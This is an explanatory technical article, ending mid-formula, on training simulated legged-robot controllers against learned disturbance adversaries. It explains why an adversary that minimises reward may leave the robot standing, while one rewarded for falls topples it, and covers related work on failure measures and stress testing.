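# Training robot controllers against adversaries that seek failures rather than low reward

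## What does an adversary do in controller training, and what is it usually asked to achieve?

Engineers train many walking robots in simulation, using reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The resulting neural network, called the controller, turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Real floors are slipperier than simulated ones, sensors drift, and people bump into robots, so engineers also disturb the simulated robot during training, hoping the controller will later cope with real conditions. In adversarial training, a second learned policy, the adversary, picks the disturbances. Its score rises when the controller does badly, so the disturbances it learns to pick depend on how engineers define doing badly.

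### A robot told to walk at 0.4 m/s

In a simple demonstration, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) told a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while an adversary pushed its body. The researchers trained the controller with open-source code from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). The rest of this example assumes that paper's settings.

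The state is everything that determines what happens next: the position and velocity of the body and of every joint, the friction of the ground, and the command. The controller receives only part of the state, called the observation, which here is 48 numbers giving the command, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity, the joint positions and velocities, and the previous joint targets. The controller acts 50 times a second. Each action is a set of target positions for the twelve joints, which a simple feedback loop turns into motor torques. After each action the simulator computes a reward, a single number. One attempt, called an episode, lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 actions, but ends early if the robot's base touches something, which Rudin and colleagues count as a crash.

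Training adjusts the controller $\pi$ to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%.

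Nothing in the formula mentions falling. Whether the controller learns to stay upright depends on what goes into $r_t$, and in this case that is a weighted sum of nine terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | match to commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | +1 |
| Angular velocity tracking | match to commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | squared up-and-down speed of the body | −4 |
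| Roll and pitch rate | squared rotation of the body off level | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | squared joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Joint torques | squared torques | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | squared rate of change of the joint targets | −0.25 |
| Collisions | number of contacts by knees, shanks and the like | −0.001 |
| Feet air time | length of steps, in seconds off the ground | +2 |

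Most of these weights are not directly comparable, because the units differ and a squared torque can be a large number, but the tracking and collision terms are. The tracking term is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the speed error in metres per second. Under a 0.4 m/s command, the robot therefore earns 1 for perfect tracking, 0.96 for walking at 0.3 m/s and 0.53 for standing still. Knocking a knee against a step reduces the reward by 0.001. There is no term for a fall, but the robot loses the reward it would have collected had the episode continued.

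This reward is fairly typical. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that locomotion rewards often have ten or more terms and that tuning their weights often takes several months. Most of that effort goes into making the robot follow its commands with a natural gait, through terms such as foot clearance (how high the feet lift) and torque penalties. Safety may be one small term in the reward, or may enter only through termination.

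### Why random pushes miss the dangerous ones

The usual way to make a controller robust is domain randomisation, which uses no adversary. The simulator draws disturbances and physical parameters at random. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its observations, and pushed its base every ten seconds by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. The practice is still common. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains humanoids to withstand contact forces, lists broad domain randomisation among the existing approaches and criticises them all for sacrificing accuracy, transfer between tasks or robustness to unfamiliar disturbances.

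A walking robot usually recovers from one moderate push within a step or two, so a weak force has to come as a series of pushes, each adding to the lean left by the last. Suppose, for illustration, that toppling the robot takes ten pushes in a row, each within the correct 90-degree range of directions, and that the simulator draws a new random push five times a second. Ten draws in a row would all be correct about once in a million tries. The series could start at 91 points in a 20-second episode, so the robot would fall roughly once in 11,500 episodes, which is too rarely for the controller to learn much.

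Shi and colleagues tested four kinds of random push on the robot walking at 0.4 m/s, all within the adversary's limit of 100 N per axis: a constant force, a new random force every two seconds, a full-strength force in a new random direction every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, even though the controller had never trained against random pushes. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

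The comparison somewhat favors the adversary, which could change its force 50 times a second, far more often than in any of the random tests. But speed does not seem to fully explain its advantage. In a separate test, the same team limited an adversary to five changes a second while also letting it alter the sideways and turning commands, and the robot still fell after 1.38 seconds on average. They also trained a controller under random forces of up to 100 N that varied five times a second. It withstood larger pushes than a controller without such training, but a learned adversary with the same force limit still made the robot fall.

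A thousand trials without a fall are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for rarer failures, from tests of five simulated humanoids trained to stand. In the median case, random testing needed 110,000 episodes to find one fall, while a search guided by a learned predictor of failure needed 33. The search chose awkward starting postures, not pushes, so the numbers do not carry over to ANYmal, but the gap gives some idea of how much random sampling can miss.

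### What the adversary may control

The most obvious way for an adversary to disturb a robot is to apply an external force. It can apply the force to the body, like a push or an uneven load, or to the feet, to imitate stumbling and slipping.

The adversary can also falsify observations. When Shi and colleagues attacked a much stronger ANYmal controller, they allowed errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, because they had measured errors of nearly that size on a real robot indoors. They left the joint sensors alone because modern ones have very little error. Commands are a third channel. The adversary takes over the joystick and requests speeds and turns that are individually reasonable but badly timed. It can also alter actions by changing the joint targets or torques on their way to the motors. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019)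 classifies attacks by whether they target observations, actions or the dynamics of the environment (such as friction or mass), and describes attacks on the dynamics as the more realistic risk.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) explains that a corrupted observation changes what the controller receives but not the physics, whereas a corrupted action or an added force changes how one state leads to the next. For example, a false tilt reading does no harm until the controller reacts to it, but a push moves the robot whatever the controller does.

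Engineers must set a perturbation range for the adversary, whichever channels it has. This range limits how large its interventions can be and how fast they can change. A force of 10,000 N would overwhelm any robot of this size, and the controller would learn nothing from it. For the stronger controller, Shi and colleagues capped forces on the feet at 15 N and speed commands at 0.5 m/s, and let no signal change by more than a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step.

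In controller training, the adversary stands in for problems such as bad footing, drifting sensors and clumsy users. It is used only in simulation and is not deployed with the robot. The word may also suggest a hacker, but that kind of adversary has its own large literature. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) survey more than 500 papers on attacks and defences, covering threats from spoofed sensors to poisoned memories.

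### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual recipe. It builds on an idea from robust control theory, that an engineer can treat an error in the model of a robot as an extra force on the robot. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference amounts to an unexpected drag at the feet. A controller that withstands every force within some limit should therefore withstand many errors in the simulator. Morimoto and Doya had put a learned "disturber" into reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks.

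They set it up as a zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is exactly the other's loss. At every step the controller $\pi$ and the adversary $\nu$ both observe the state and both act. The controller receives $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. The aim is a controller that does as well as possible against the worst adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi,\nu).$$

Solving this exactly is infeasible when forces and joint angles are continuous, so training alternated between the controller and the adversary. The controller trains for some number of updates against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed controller, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep training because the controller could learn the patterns in a fixed adversary's behavior.

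The tests used five simulated bodies, most of which move only in a vertical plane. For each task, the team trained 50 controllers with an adversary and 50 baseline controllers without one, varying the random seed within each group. The table gives the total reward of the best controller from each group when tested without an adversary.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | Adversarial training |
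|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link body in fluid) | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

HalfCheetah and Walker2d gained 7% and 8%, the pendulum showed no change, and Swimmer and Hopper lost about 1%. Averages over all 50 controllers favored adversarial training more clearly, putting it ahead on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. Pinto and colleagues then froze the controllers and trained new adversaries against them. In separate tests, they changed the robots' mass and the ground friction. The adversarially trained controllers generally kept more of their reward.

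Pictures of the pendulum task show why a learned adversary finds harmful pushes that random pushing misses. When the cart is still and the pole is leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up even more to stay beneath the pole. A push the other way would do less, since the cart could slow down.

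All of these results are measured in reward. Pinto and colleagues describe their adversary as "rewarded only for the failure of the protagonist" (the controller), but in their equations it receives the negative of the task reward, and they did not report how often anything fell. These two objectives are nearly the same for a pole on a cart, where keeping the pole up is the whole task, but they may not be for a robot with nine reward terms.

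Later work on legged robots first kept the zero-sum game and then changed it. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes a quadruped study by Long and colleagues that used a zero-sum game between a walking controller and a learned source of disturbances. *Keep on Going* itself trains humanoids in a non-zero-sum game, where the two players optimise different quantities and one player's gain need not be the other's loss. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still credits the 2017 paper for the game between a controller and an adversary that injects forces or shifts physical parameters.

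### Counting failures separately

To reward an adversary for failures, one first has to measure them apart from the task. Constrained reinforcement learning has a standard way to do so. Beside the reward, the simulator computes a cost, a second signal that counts or grades safety violations. The discounted sum of costs is $J_C(\pi)$, defined just as $J(\pi)$ is for rewards, and the constrained problem is

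$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The goal is to find the controller that does the task best among those whose expected cost stays below the threshold $d$. There can be several costs, each with its own threshold.

Kim and colleagues used this to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. Several of their costs are either 0 or 1. One is 1 whenever the robot touches itself or any part other than a foot touches the terrain, and another is 1 when the body is too low or too tilted. The average of such a cost is the share of time the robot spends in bad states, so an engineer can pick the threshold directly. For example, allowing body contact in 1% of steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, gives a threshold of $d = 0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$. Other costs are graded, such as the speed at which a foot slides along the ground. With gait, posture and hardware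 limits moved into costs, three reward terms were enough.

A threshold of this kind bounds an expected value, so any particular fall can still happen. Kim and colleagues wanted a limit of zero for some violations but used a small positive number, because a controller that acts with some randomness can hardly meet a limit of zero. They trained their robots on random terrain with domain randomisation and did not use a learned adversary.

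An adversary in this setting could target either quantity. A reward-minimising adversary, the kind Pinto and colleagues introduced, chooses disturbances that make $J(\pi,\nu)$ small. A failure-seeking adversary chooses disturbances that make $J_C(\pi,\nu)$ large, regardless of how they affect the robot's speed or torques. The choice of objective can matter because, when the reward consists mostly of tracking and effort terms, disturbances that lower it won't necessarily cause more failures.

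## Why can an adversary that minimises reward leave the robot on its feet?

When the simulated ANYmal falls, the episode ends and the controller receives no further reward. A fall therefore helps a reward-minimising adversary only if the controller would otherwise have gained more reward. Under a strong attack, the controller may instead receive negative reward at every step, because the robot staggers along at the wrong speed and strains its motors. The adversary then reduces the total reward further by keeping the robot on its feet.

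### What a fall is worth

Suppose the attacked robot earns the same reward $r$ at every step until it falls at step $T$, and nothing afterwards. The adversary's return is the negative of the controller's discounted sum:

$$-\frac{r\,(1-\gamma^{T})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the discount factor of 0.99 from the ANYmal example and a reward of $r=-0.2$ per step, an adversary that keeps the robot walking badly forever collects a discounted total of 20. An adversary that topples it at step 50, one second into the episode, collects 7.9. A real episode stops after 1,000 steps, but this barely changes the comparison because later steps add almost nothing at this discount.

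The nine reward weights given earlier can produce a reward like −0.2. For example, missing the commanded speed by 0.6 m/s still adds 0.24, and turning exactly as commanded adds 0.5. Torques of 60 Nm in all twelve joints subtract 0.86, and bobbing up and down at 0.15 m/s subtracts 0.09. Ignoring the other terms, the total is about −0.2. The tracking terms never go below zero, so the adversary needs the penalties on effort and rough motion to make the total negative.

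Adding a survival bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays up makes $r=0.8$. Endless bad walking then gives the adversary −80 and a fall at step 50 gives −31.6, so toppling the robot is now the better choice. The bonus is the same at every step, so it doesn't change which gait is best for a robot that never falls, and it matters only because a fall ends it.

A designer can also charge the controller a one-off penalty $P$ at the moment of the fall. For a negative $r$, the adversary's return becomes

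$$\frac{|r|}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^{T}\left(P-\frac{|r|}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which with these numbers is $20+0.99^{T}(P-20)$. If $P$ is below 20, every fall lowers the adversary's return, whenever it happens. If $P$ is above 20, every fall raises it, and earlier falls raise it more.

| Controller's reward under attack | Adversary's return if the robot never falls | If it falls at step 50 | More profitable for the adversary |
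|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 per step | 20 | 7.9 | keeping it up |
| −0.2 per step, fall penalty 10 | 20 | 13.9 | keeping it up |
| −0.2 per step, fall penalty 30 | 20 | 26.1 | toppling it |
| 0.8 per step (survival bonus of 1) | −80 | −31.6 | toppling it |

The threshold $|r|/(1-\gamma)$ depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $|r| = 0.2$, a fall penalty of 4 would be enough at $\gamma = 0.95$, but at $\gamma = 0.999$ it would have to be 200. A fall penalty that looks large beside the other reward terms may therefore still be too small.

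Training against this adversary could teach the controller to fall early, unless it finds a way of walking that brings the reward back above zero. At −0.2 a step with no penalty for falling, the controller gets −20 if the robot stays up and −7.9 if it falls after a second.

### A known problem, seen from the other side

Researchers have known for years that the sign of the reward can determine whether a controller prolongs an episode or ends it early. *DERAIL* (2020) illustrates this with a three-state task in which an agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter the third and end the episode. If the agent earns +1 at every step, it should keep moving between the first two states, and if it earns −1, it should end the episode at once. Negating the reward turns either version into the other, so an adversary that minimises reward gains by prolonging the episode exactly when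 the agent gains by ending it.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to software that implicitly gives the final state a reward of 0. An agent that expects negative rewards therefore prefers to end the episode, while one that expects positive rewards prefers to prolong it. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the reward. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) says designers can control the bias this way, but warns that it may cause serious problems for users who don't know about it.

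*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the effect for an inverted pendulum. When the reward could go negative, ending failed episodes early created false optima, where failing quickly scored better than any similar strategy. Adding an alive bonus removed these optima, and the paper notes that many benchmark tasks include one. This may help explain why the zero-sum method looked adequate on early benchmarks. When staying upright earns a large reward, an adversary can greatly reduce the total by making the robot fall.

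Published locomotion rewards vary a lot on this point:

- *LocoFormer* (2025), which trains one controller for many robot bodies, pays an alive reward of 1.
- *Around the World* (2026), on a 270-gram quadruped, has a survival term with a weight of only 0.2, beside 3.0 for tracking forward speed.
- *SWAP* (2026), on quadruped parkour, has neither a survival bonus nor a fall penalty among its key reward terms, though it does charge 1 for each hip or shank contact.
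- *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) subtracts an explicit cost for falling.

Neither adding a survival bonus nor setting negative rewards to zero guarantees that a reward-minimising adversary would try to make the robot fall. If an attack reduced the rest of the reward to −0.2, a survival bonus of 0.2 would bring the total to zero, and the adversary would do equally well whether the robot fell or stayed up. Under a harsher attack, the total would be negative, so the adversary would do better by keeping the robot up. If all negative rewards were set to zero, the worst possible walking would earn the controller the same reward as a fall, so the adversary would again have no reason to prefer a fall.

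In some older experiments, minimising reward probably does encourage the adversary to make the robot fall. In the quadruped task of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), the reward includes a measure of how upright the torso is and encourages progress towards a goal, and the episode ends if the robot flips over. As long as the total reward stays positive, flipping the robot is a good way to minimise it, because the robot earns nothing after the episode ends.

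Real attacks don't produce the same reward at every step, so the adversary has to compare the reward the controller would collect from now on under continued attack with the reward it would receive for falling now. The result can change within an episode. For example, a fall may reduce the total reward while the robot is still walking well, but not once the attack has made it stagger.

A survival bonus makes a fall worth causing, but it doesn't make it easy for the adversary to learn how. Suppose an undisturbed robot earns 1.5 a step, which gives the adversary a score of −150. The adversary could gradually raise its score to −80 by spoiling the robot's tracking, since each small improvement increases the score. A well-timed series of pushes may add little until the robot falls. Learning could therefore stall at −80, even though a fall at step 50 would give −31.6.

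### The direct test on ANYmal

Shi and colleagues compared the two objectives. Their failure-seeking reward subtracts 1 for every step the robot stays up and adds smaller rewards, called shaping terms, for tilting or shaking the body and for pushing joint torques past their limits. The shaping terms indicate when the adversary is close to making the robot fall. The researchers then trained one adversary on the negative of the locomotion reward from Rudin and colleagues' code, and three more on versions of the failure-seeking reward with parts removed.

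| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-seeking, complete | 240 | yes |
| Negative of the locomotion reward | 320 | no |
| Failure-seeking, survival term removed | 280 | no |
| Failure-seeking, tilt and shaking terms removed | 650 | yes |
| Failure-seeking, torque term removed | 720 | yes |

The reward-minimising adversary learned to make the robot track its commands poorly and use larger torques, but the robot stayed up. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall gives a reward of zero, while bad walking keeps producing penalties that lower the total reward. This is the case where $r$ is negative and there is no fall penalty.

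The third row supports the same explanation, perhaps more cleanly. Without the survival term, the adversary is rewarded for tilt, shaking and excess torque, and a fall ends that reward. If it received 0.3 for each step the robot staggered, its return would be 30 for endless staggering and only 11.8 for a fall at step 50. Subtracting 1 for each step the robot survives changes those returns to −70 and −27.6, which makes the fall the better option. So an adversary rewarded entirely for unsafe-looking motion can still have a reason to avoid the failure itself.

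The last two rows show that the shaping terms mainly affected speed. Removing either the tilt and shaking terms or the torque term roughly tripled the number of iterations, but the adversary still toppled the robot.

This is one small experiment, though. For each row, Shi and colleagues report only success or failure, with no fall rate, error bars or number of random seeds, and they don't say which of their two ANYmal controllers they attacked. They also don't report the reward per step under attack, so we can't check whether it was negative. They didn't try the obvious fix of keeping the negated reward and adding a survival bonus or a sufficiently large fall penalty. If the derivation is right, that adversary should also have had an incentive to topple the robot.

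Most importantly, the test measures the attacks, not the controllers trained against them. It shows that an adversary trained on one negated locomotion reward failed to cause falls. To measure how much the choice of adversary matters for training, one would have to harden one copy of a controller against each type, with the same perturbation range, and then attack both copies again.

Some later work adopts the failure-seeking objective without comparing it with a purely reward-minimising adversary. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Keep on Going*, rewards its adversary for falls and instability. It compares the resulting controllers with ones trained without disturbances, with domain randomisation, and against an adversary that attacks at every step.

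Their adversary also has a mixed objective, which is to maximise its own expected return minus the controller's. When the controller's future reward is positive, subtracting it gives the adversary a further incentive to cause a fall. When that reward is negative, subtracting it rewards the adversary for keeping the robot on its feet, so the adversary benefits from a fall only if the reward for the fall is larger.

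In driving, *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) separates the adversary's objective from the driving agent's so that the adversary concentrates on causing safety-critical events. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat reward and safety separately, which is that the action that most reduces reward need not be the one that most violates a safety constraint. An adversary that optimises a single weighted sum of the two can therefore miss the worst case for safety.

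### The same mismatch in image classifiers

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument further for image classifiers. The attacker changes an image slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the classifier pick the wrong label. The defender trains the classifier to label the changed images correctly. Ideally, both would use the error itself, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But the error jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope for gradient methods to follow. In standard practice, both use a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

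If the classifier picks a wrong label, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy (using base-2 logarithms) is at least 1. A defender who pushes the cross-entropy below 1 therefore guarantees a correct answer. Raising it is a poor target for an attacker, because the classifier can still be correct when the cross-entropy is above 1.

Robey and colleagues give an example that can be worked through with ten classes. Suppose one change to the image leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The classifier is almost guessing, but it is still right, and the cross-entropy is 3.2 bits. Another change gives the correct label 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 1.03 bits. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and misses the error.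 The classifier that is almost guessing is much like the staggering robot, which earns little reward but stays on its feet.

Even the best possible cross-entropy attack can fail when a successful attack exists. For example, a classifier may give three labels scores of $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$ at the point $(x_1,x_2)$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first label is correct, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy moves it to $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the correct label still wins. Moving it the same distance diagonally, to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the third label wins. Cross-entropy is 1.40 bits after the failed attack and 1.33 bits after the successful one, so even a perfect optimiser would return the attack that fails.

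Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, a difference that means a misclassification when it is positive. The attacker does this for each wrong label in turn and keeps the largest result. They prove that if the true maximum is positive, the attack succeeds, and otherwise no change within the limit could have produced an error. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

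They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained the usual way, against a ten-step cross-entropy attack, peaked at 45.9% accuracy under a stronger 40-step attack but fell to 39.5% by the end of training. With the new objective, also at ten steps, accuracy peaked at 45.2% and ended at 45.0%. The new objective mostly helped by preventing the decline. There was little difference between the best versions from each run, and the new method took considerably more computation to train.

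An attack using the new objective gave accuracy estimates within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine leading robust classifiers. It ran about five times faster than AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

### What carries over to robots

The central point does apply to robots: an adversary can fully succeed at raising a substitute quantity without ever causing the event the engineer cares about. The remedy also suggests a useful design, in which the adversary optimises a graded measure that crosses zero exactly when failure begins.

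Cross-entropy bounds the classification error from above, so a low enough value rules out an error. Task reward gives no such guarantee about falls. A robot that earns 1.5 a step for 19 seconds and then falls has a discounted return of nearly 150, while one that staggers for the full 20 seconds at −0.2 a step has a discounted return of −20. Minimising reward therefore doesn't necessarily cause falls, nor does maximising it necessarily prevent them.

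Robey and colleagues' proof also assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum for each of a limited number of wrong labels. A robot's adversary has to choose hundreds of disturbances in sequence and learn by trial and error which ones led to a fall, so even a perfect measure of failure doesn't guarantee that it will find a fall that exists. However, reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable reward, so an adversary can learn, if slowly, from a signal that only records whether the robot fell. Shi and colleagues needed shaping terms to speed up learning, whereas image attackers need a smooth objective to use gradients at all.

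In classification, everyone agrees that the error is what matters, and cross-entropy is a proxy for it. In robotics, however, the task reward may fairly describe what the engineer wants, including speed, smoothness and low effort. A zero-sum adversary, which minimises that reward, then serves its purpose even if the robot never falls.

Zhang and colleagues apply the classifier argument to humanoid control. They write that zero-sum training can produce a weak adversary and a controller overfitted to it, and give this as a reason for their non-zero-sum design. This is plausible, but their results can't confirm it because they have no zero-sum baseline.

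Making the game non-zero-sum also doesn't make an adversary seek failures. Two papers do this for driving without directing the adversary to look for crashes. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still gives the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, but adds a cooperative term that makes strong disturbances less attractive while the controller is weak. *ARC* (2021) adds a training loss for the controller instead, because zero-sum training in its driving experiments made the controller either too cautious or so specialised in the adversary's behavior that it could no longer drive normally.

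### The case for minimising reward

An engineer can build a reward-minimising adversary without defining failure, by negating the reward already written for the robot. A failure-seeking adversary is trained to cause only the failures someone has listed, and the list can be incomplete. Shi and colleagues had to give the adversary a different set of reward weights for each type of failure: falls, self-collisions and overloaded joints.

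Poor performance can be harmful even when the robot stays upright. A delivery robot that drifts off course at 0.6 m/s, for example, never arrives. An adversary rewarded only for falls gains nothing by causing that drift, making the robot waste energy, or making its joints work hard within their limits, so the controller gets little practice in correcting these problems.

In the zero-sum game, the controller's expected return against the worst possible adversary is a lower bound on its expected return under any disturbance within the perturbation range. In practice, training finds only an approximate worst case, so this bound is more of an aim than a guarantee, but it is a sensible aim when the reward measures what the engineer cares about.

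Reward minimisation may also be enough to find falls, provided that walking under attack still yields more reward than falling. An engineer can check this before choosing an objective by training a reward-minimising adversary, recording the controller's reward per step under attack, and comparing the discounted total with the value of a fall. If the total is lower, a larger fall penalty or a survival bonus will make falling the lower-reward outcome.

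In a zero-sum game, adding a very large fall penalty changes the controller's reward too, and the controller may learn to move very little or not at all. The engineer could instead add the penalty only to the reward that the adversary minimises. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, and as the penalty grew, the adversary would in effect become a failure-seeking one.

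## How is a failure turned into an objective the adversary can learn from?

A failure-seeking adversary learns by increasing a number, and an engineer can turn a failure such as a fall into a number in several ways. Let $T_F$ be the first step at which the robot enters a state the engineer has defined as a failure, or infinity if it never does, and let $H$ be the last step of the episode.

### Five measures of failure

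- The probability of failure within the time limit is $\Pr(T_F \le H)$. A fall in the first second counts as much as a fall in the last.
- The expected time to failure is $\mathbb{E}[\min(T_F, H)]$, which the adversary tries to shorten. An episode without a failure counts as $H$, because otherwise one such episode would make the average infinite.
- The discounted cost is $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]$. If the cost is 1 at the moment of failure, 0 before it, and the episode then ends, this equals $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T_F}]$, so early failures count for more.
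- The severity at failure is $\mathbb{E}[s(x_{T_F})\,\mathbf{1}(T_F \le H)]$, where $s$ grades the damage in the failed state $x_{T_F}$ and the second factor is 1 if a failure happened and 0 if not.
- The smallest safety margin is $\mathbb{E}[\min_{t \le H} m(x_t)]$, where $m$ is positive in safe states and negative once the robot has failed. The adversary tries to lower it, and near misses help.

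These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. In an invented example, a robot fails when its body drops below 30 cm. Under attack A, the robot stumbles ten seconds into 60 of every 100 episodes, and its body dips to 28 cm at a downward speed of 0.3 m/s. In the other 40, the body's lowest point is 32 cm. Attack B throws the robot to the ground two seconds into 5 of every 100 episodes. The body falls at 3 m/s and ends up at 10 cm. In the other 95, it stays above 45 cm.

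| Measure, over 20-second episodes | A: many stumbles | B: rare violent falls | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 60% | 5% | A |
| Expected time to failure | 14.0 s | 19.1 s | A |
| Discounted cost (discount 0.99, 50 steps a second) | 0.004 | 0.018 | B |
| Severity, as downward speed | 0.18 | 0.15 | A |
| Severity, as squared downward speed | 0.05 | 0.45 | B |
| Smallest margin | −0.4 cm | about 13 cm | A |

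An adversary trained on the probability of failure would learn attack A, and its objective would give it no incentive to look for attack B. Grading failures by severity doesn't settle which attack ranks first either, because the ranking flips when the engineer uses squared speed, which is closer to impact energy, instead of speed. Discounted cost ranks B first only because B's falls happen at two seconds and A's at ten.

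Real attacks can also rank differently by speed and by violence. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated ANYmal with a joystick. Only three succeeded. The fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average and left the robot rolling at 1.77 rad/s as it fell. The slowest needed 11.5 seconds but produced the most violent falls of the three, at 2.80 rad/s. The learned adversary was faster than all three and caused more violent falls, with a roll rate of 5.04 rad/s, though its reward includes a term for fast rolling, which may partly explain the violence.

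The severity of a failure matters more for robots that fall often. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trained two-legged robots to fall softly, using a reward that balances reaching a chosen end pose against reducing impact and protecting critical parts. Reversing the sign of the damage terms in such a reward would reward an adversary for finding damaging falls.

### Why the bare event teaches little

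The simplest reward gives the adversary 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning works by comparing outcomes, so an adversary that has never caused a fall can't tell which of its actions work better, because they have all received 0. In the earlier invented example, random pushes toppled the robot about once in 11,500 episodes. An adversary that starts out pushing at random would spend nearly all its training on episodes with a reward of 0.

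Charging the adversary 1 for every step the robot survives looks more informative, because there is now a signal at every step. But if the robot falls at step $T$, the discounted total is

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the survival penalty is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a single reward of 100 at the moment of the fall. Until the adversary causes its first fall, every full episode scores about −100, which gives it no more to learn from than a score of 0 would.

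Engineers who test aircraft and driving software face the same problem. Adaptive stress testing, a method that uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for likely failures, adds a distance to the reward. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) gives it in this form:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the episode continues} \\ -\alpha - \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(s) & \text{if it ends without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

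Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the environment would produce disturbance $a$ by itself, and $\mathrm{Dist}(s)$ measures how far the final state is from a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) uses the final gap between a pedestrian and a car. A run that ends with a 2-metre gap scores better than one that ends with a 5-metre gap, even though neither hit anyone, and this difference guides the search toward a collision. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large, so finding any failure comes first, and the log-probabilities then favor the more likely failures among those found.

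Measuring the distance to failure only at the end of an episode works less well for walking robots, because a robot that almost fell at five seconds and then recovered ends as upright as one that was never in trouble. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds a heuristic reward at every step, which could give the adversary credit for the near-fall when it happens. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to weigh a failure's severity as well as its likelihood.

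### Shi and colleagues' reward, term by term

For ANYmal, Shi and colleagues count as failures the events that usually end a training episode, such as falling over or hitting the base, where most of the weight and sensors are. Their adversary receives at each step

$$-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}}\sum_j \max\!\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1,\;0\right).$$

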